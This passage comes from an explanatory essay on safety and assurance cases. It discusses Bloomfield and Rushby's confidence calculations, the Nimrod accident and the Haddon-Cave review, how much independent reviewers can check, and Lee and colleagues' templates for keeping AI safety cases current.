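Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for releasing a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method isn't vulnerable to these counterexamples. They no longer recommend their earlier method for general use because it multiplied confidences at every step, which always gave a very low figure at the top. For example, twenty claims with 95% confidence each give 36%. For separate hazards, the new method averages the confidences, weighted by risk. With equal weights, it would also give 95% for the 21 hazards, so only the logical check can protect against the counterexamples, by rejecting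 an argument with an unsupported claim before anyone calculates a number. The check works when confidence in the last hazard is zero, but if it is 60%, reviewers may accept the claim, and the average is then 98%.

The reply is therefore convincing only if the reviewers are strict. It also rests on derivations and small examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. A team can still use the numbers, even if they are inaccurate, to see which doubt matters most. In the example with two tests, the shared dataset matters most whether s is 2% or 4%.

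### The Nimrod and the search for confirmation

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, a danger that design changes had created decades earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft not long before the accident. He found that the safety case left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and that those involved widely assumed the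 Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence of safety because fatal fires are so rare.

The case supports Leveson's warning, but it doesn't test safety cases in isolation, because Haddon-Cave also found careless work and poor management, which could have ruined any other method. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easy for the operators to understand.

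Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter the bias by making the search for defeaters part of the method. In one of the techniques in Graydon and Holloway's survey, analysts rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is. Its inventors reported that this helped reviewers in early use, but they had not tested it in an experiment. A developer can satisfy either procedure by listing objections that are easy to answer, so it makes sense to give the search to someone who gains nothing from approval.

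Two reviewers of an assurance case can estimate how many flaws they have missed. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true total is probably higher, because both reviewers find the obvious flaws first.

### Do safety cases improve decisions?

Britain began to favour safety cases after a committee concluded in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and soon went out of date. These are good reasons to try safety cases, but they don't show that safety cases work. Accident figures from before and after their introduction are hard to interpret, because industries usually change equipment, training and inspections in the same years.

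The direct evidence for the benefits of assurance cases is mostly experience and opinion. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill collected arguments for and against the claimed benefits from more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. A review like this can't measure how many accidents assurance cases prevent, though it can show why engineers value them.

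The evidence for making the arguments more formal is no better. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that writing them in formal logic will improve them or be worthwhile, partly because fewer people could then read them. Pilots or pharmacists, for example, couldn't point out a false assumption if they were unable to follow the notation.

Researchers could answer part of the question with an experiment. They could plant faults in the documents for a simulated car, give some assessors a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count the faults each group finds. This would test assessors' decisions but not safety outcomes, because fatal accidents are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference.

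### What an independent reviewer can check

QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser for the Nimrod. According to Haddon-Cave, it approved the safety case without properly reading BAE Systems' reports. Independent approval adds little confidence unless the reviewer has the time, access and authority to find faults.

The scope of a review matters as much. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's programme for first responders, for example, is evidence about the company's emergency procedures. It doesn't establish how the cars behave at emergency scenes, or whether Waymo's limits for releasing new software are strict enough.

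What a reviewer can find depends on what the developer hands over:

| Available to the reviewer | Faults the reviewer can find | Faults that may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The written argument | Missing hazards, ambiguous requirements | Evidence that is wrong or doesn't exist |
| Summary test results as well | Small samples, results that miss their limits | Failures concentrated in one group of people |
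| Results for every test case | Concentrated failures, correlated errors | Wrong labels, test images that also appear in the training data |
| The datasets | Wrong labels, gaps, shared images | Failures on inputs outside the datasets |
| The means to run the model | Failures in new tests that the reviewer designs | Very rare failures, faults in later versions |

Even the first rows are useful. The written requirement alone showed that the stop-sign detector's limit on false detections could be read as the opposite of what was intended. Finding that SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected a construction worker far more often than other people required detailed results.

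A developer that wants to keep its model secret can run the reviewer's test images itself and return the outputs. If the reviewer chooses 300 independent scenes and the model makes no error, the error rate for scenes of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. The reviewer must keep the scenes secret until the test and confirm that the tested version is the one in the cars.

### When the evidence changes

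A review applies to the system as it was when reviewed. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose ways to keep a case current when a model changes or its developer discovers new risks. They reviewed 112 studies and developed a set of templates, mainly for generative AI and AI agents. Their worked example is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so we can't assume the templates suit cars without testing them there.

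When evidence is incomplete, they start by claiming only that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a certain context and with certain controls in place. If testing reveals a new risk, the developer looks for its cause, introduces a remedy, tests again and states how much uncertainty is left. Because evidence also changes, they want each version of the case to record which tests and controls support which claims, and they want defined events to trigger updates. They also envisage separate tools for writing cases, checking them and storing approved versions, so that a regulator can see what changed.

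Some of their sample arguments are weaker than the structure around them. One is that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that were in use for more than a year. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning can't guarantee future behaviour, and Waymo's school-bus fault shows why, since it appeared only when a new prediction method was combined with an old rule. Another argument assumes that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks", which is what a safety case has to show. A third is that a system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below a limit of 0.25, but the uncertainty in the score isn't given. If the standard error were 0.05, the 95% interval would reach 0.28, which is above the limit.

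Update triggers would still be useful for car and ordering models that are retrained often. A new version of a detector could automatically mark every test of the old one as out of date, and the team would then have to repeat each test or explain why its result still holds. But the software can only follow links that someone has recorded. If the safety case had not linked the rule about making way for buses to the prediction method, a trigger would have marked the prediction tests for review but not the bus rule.
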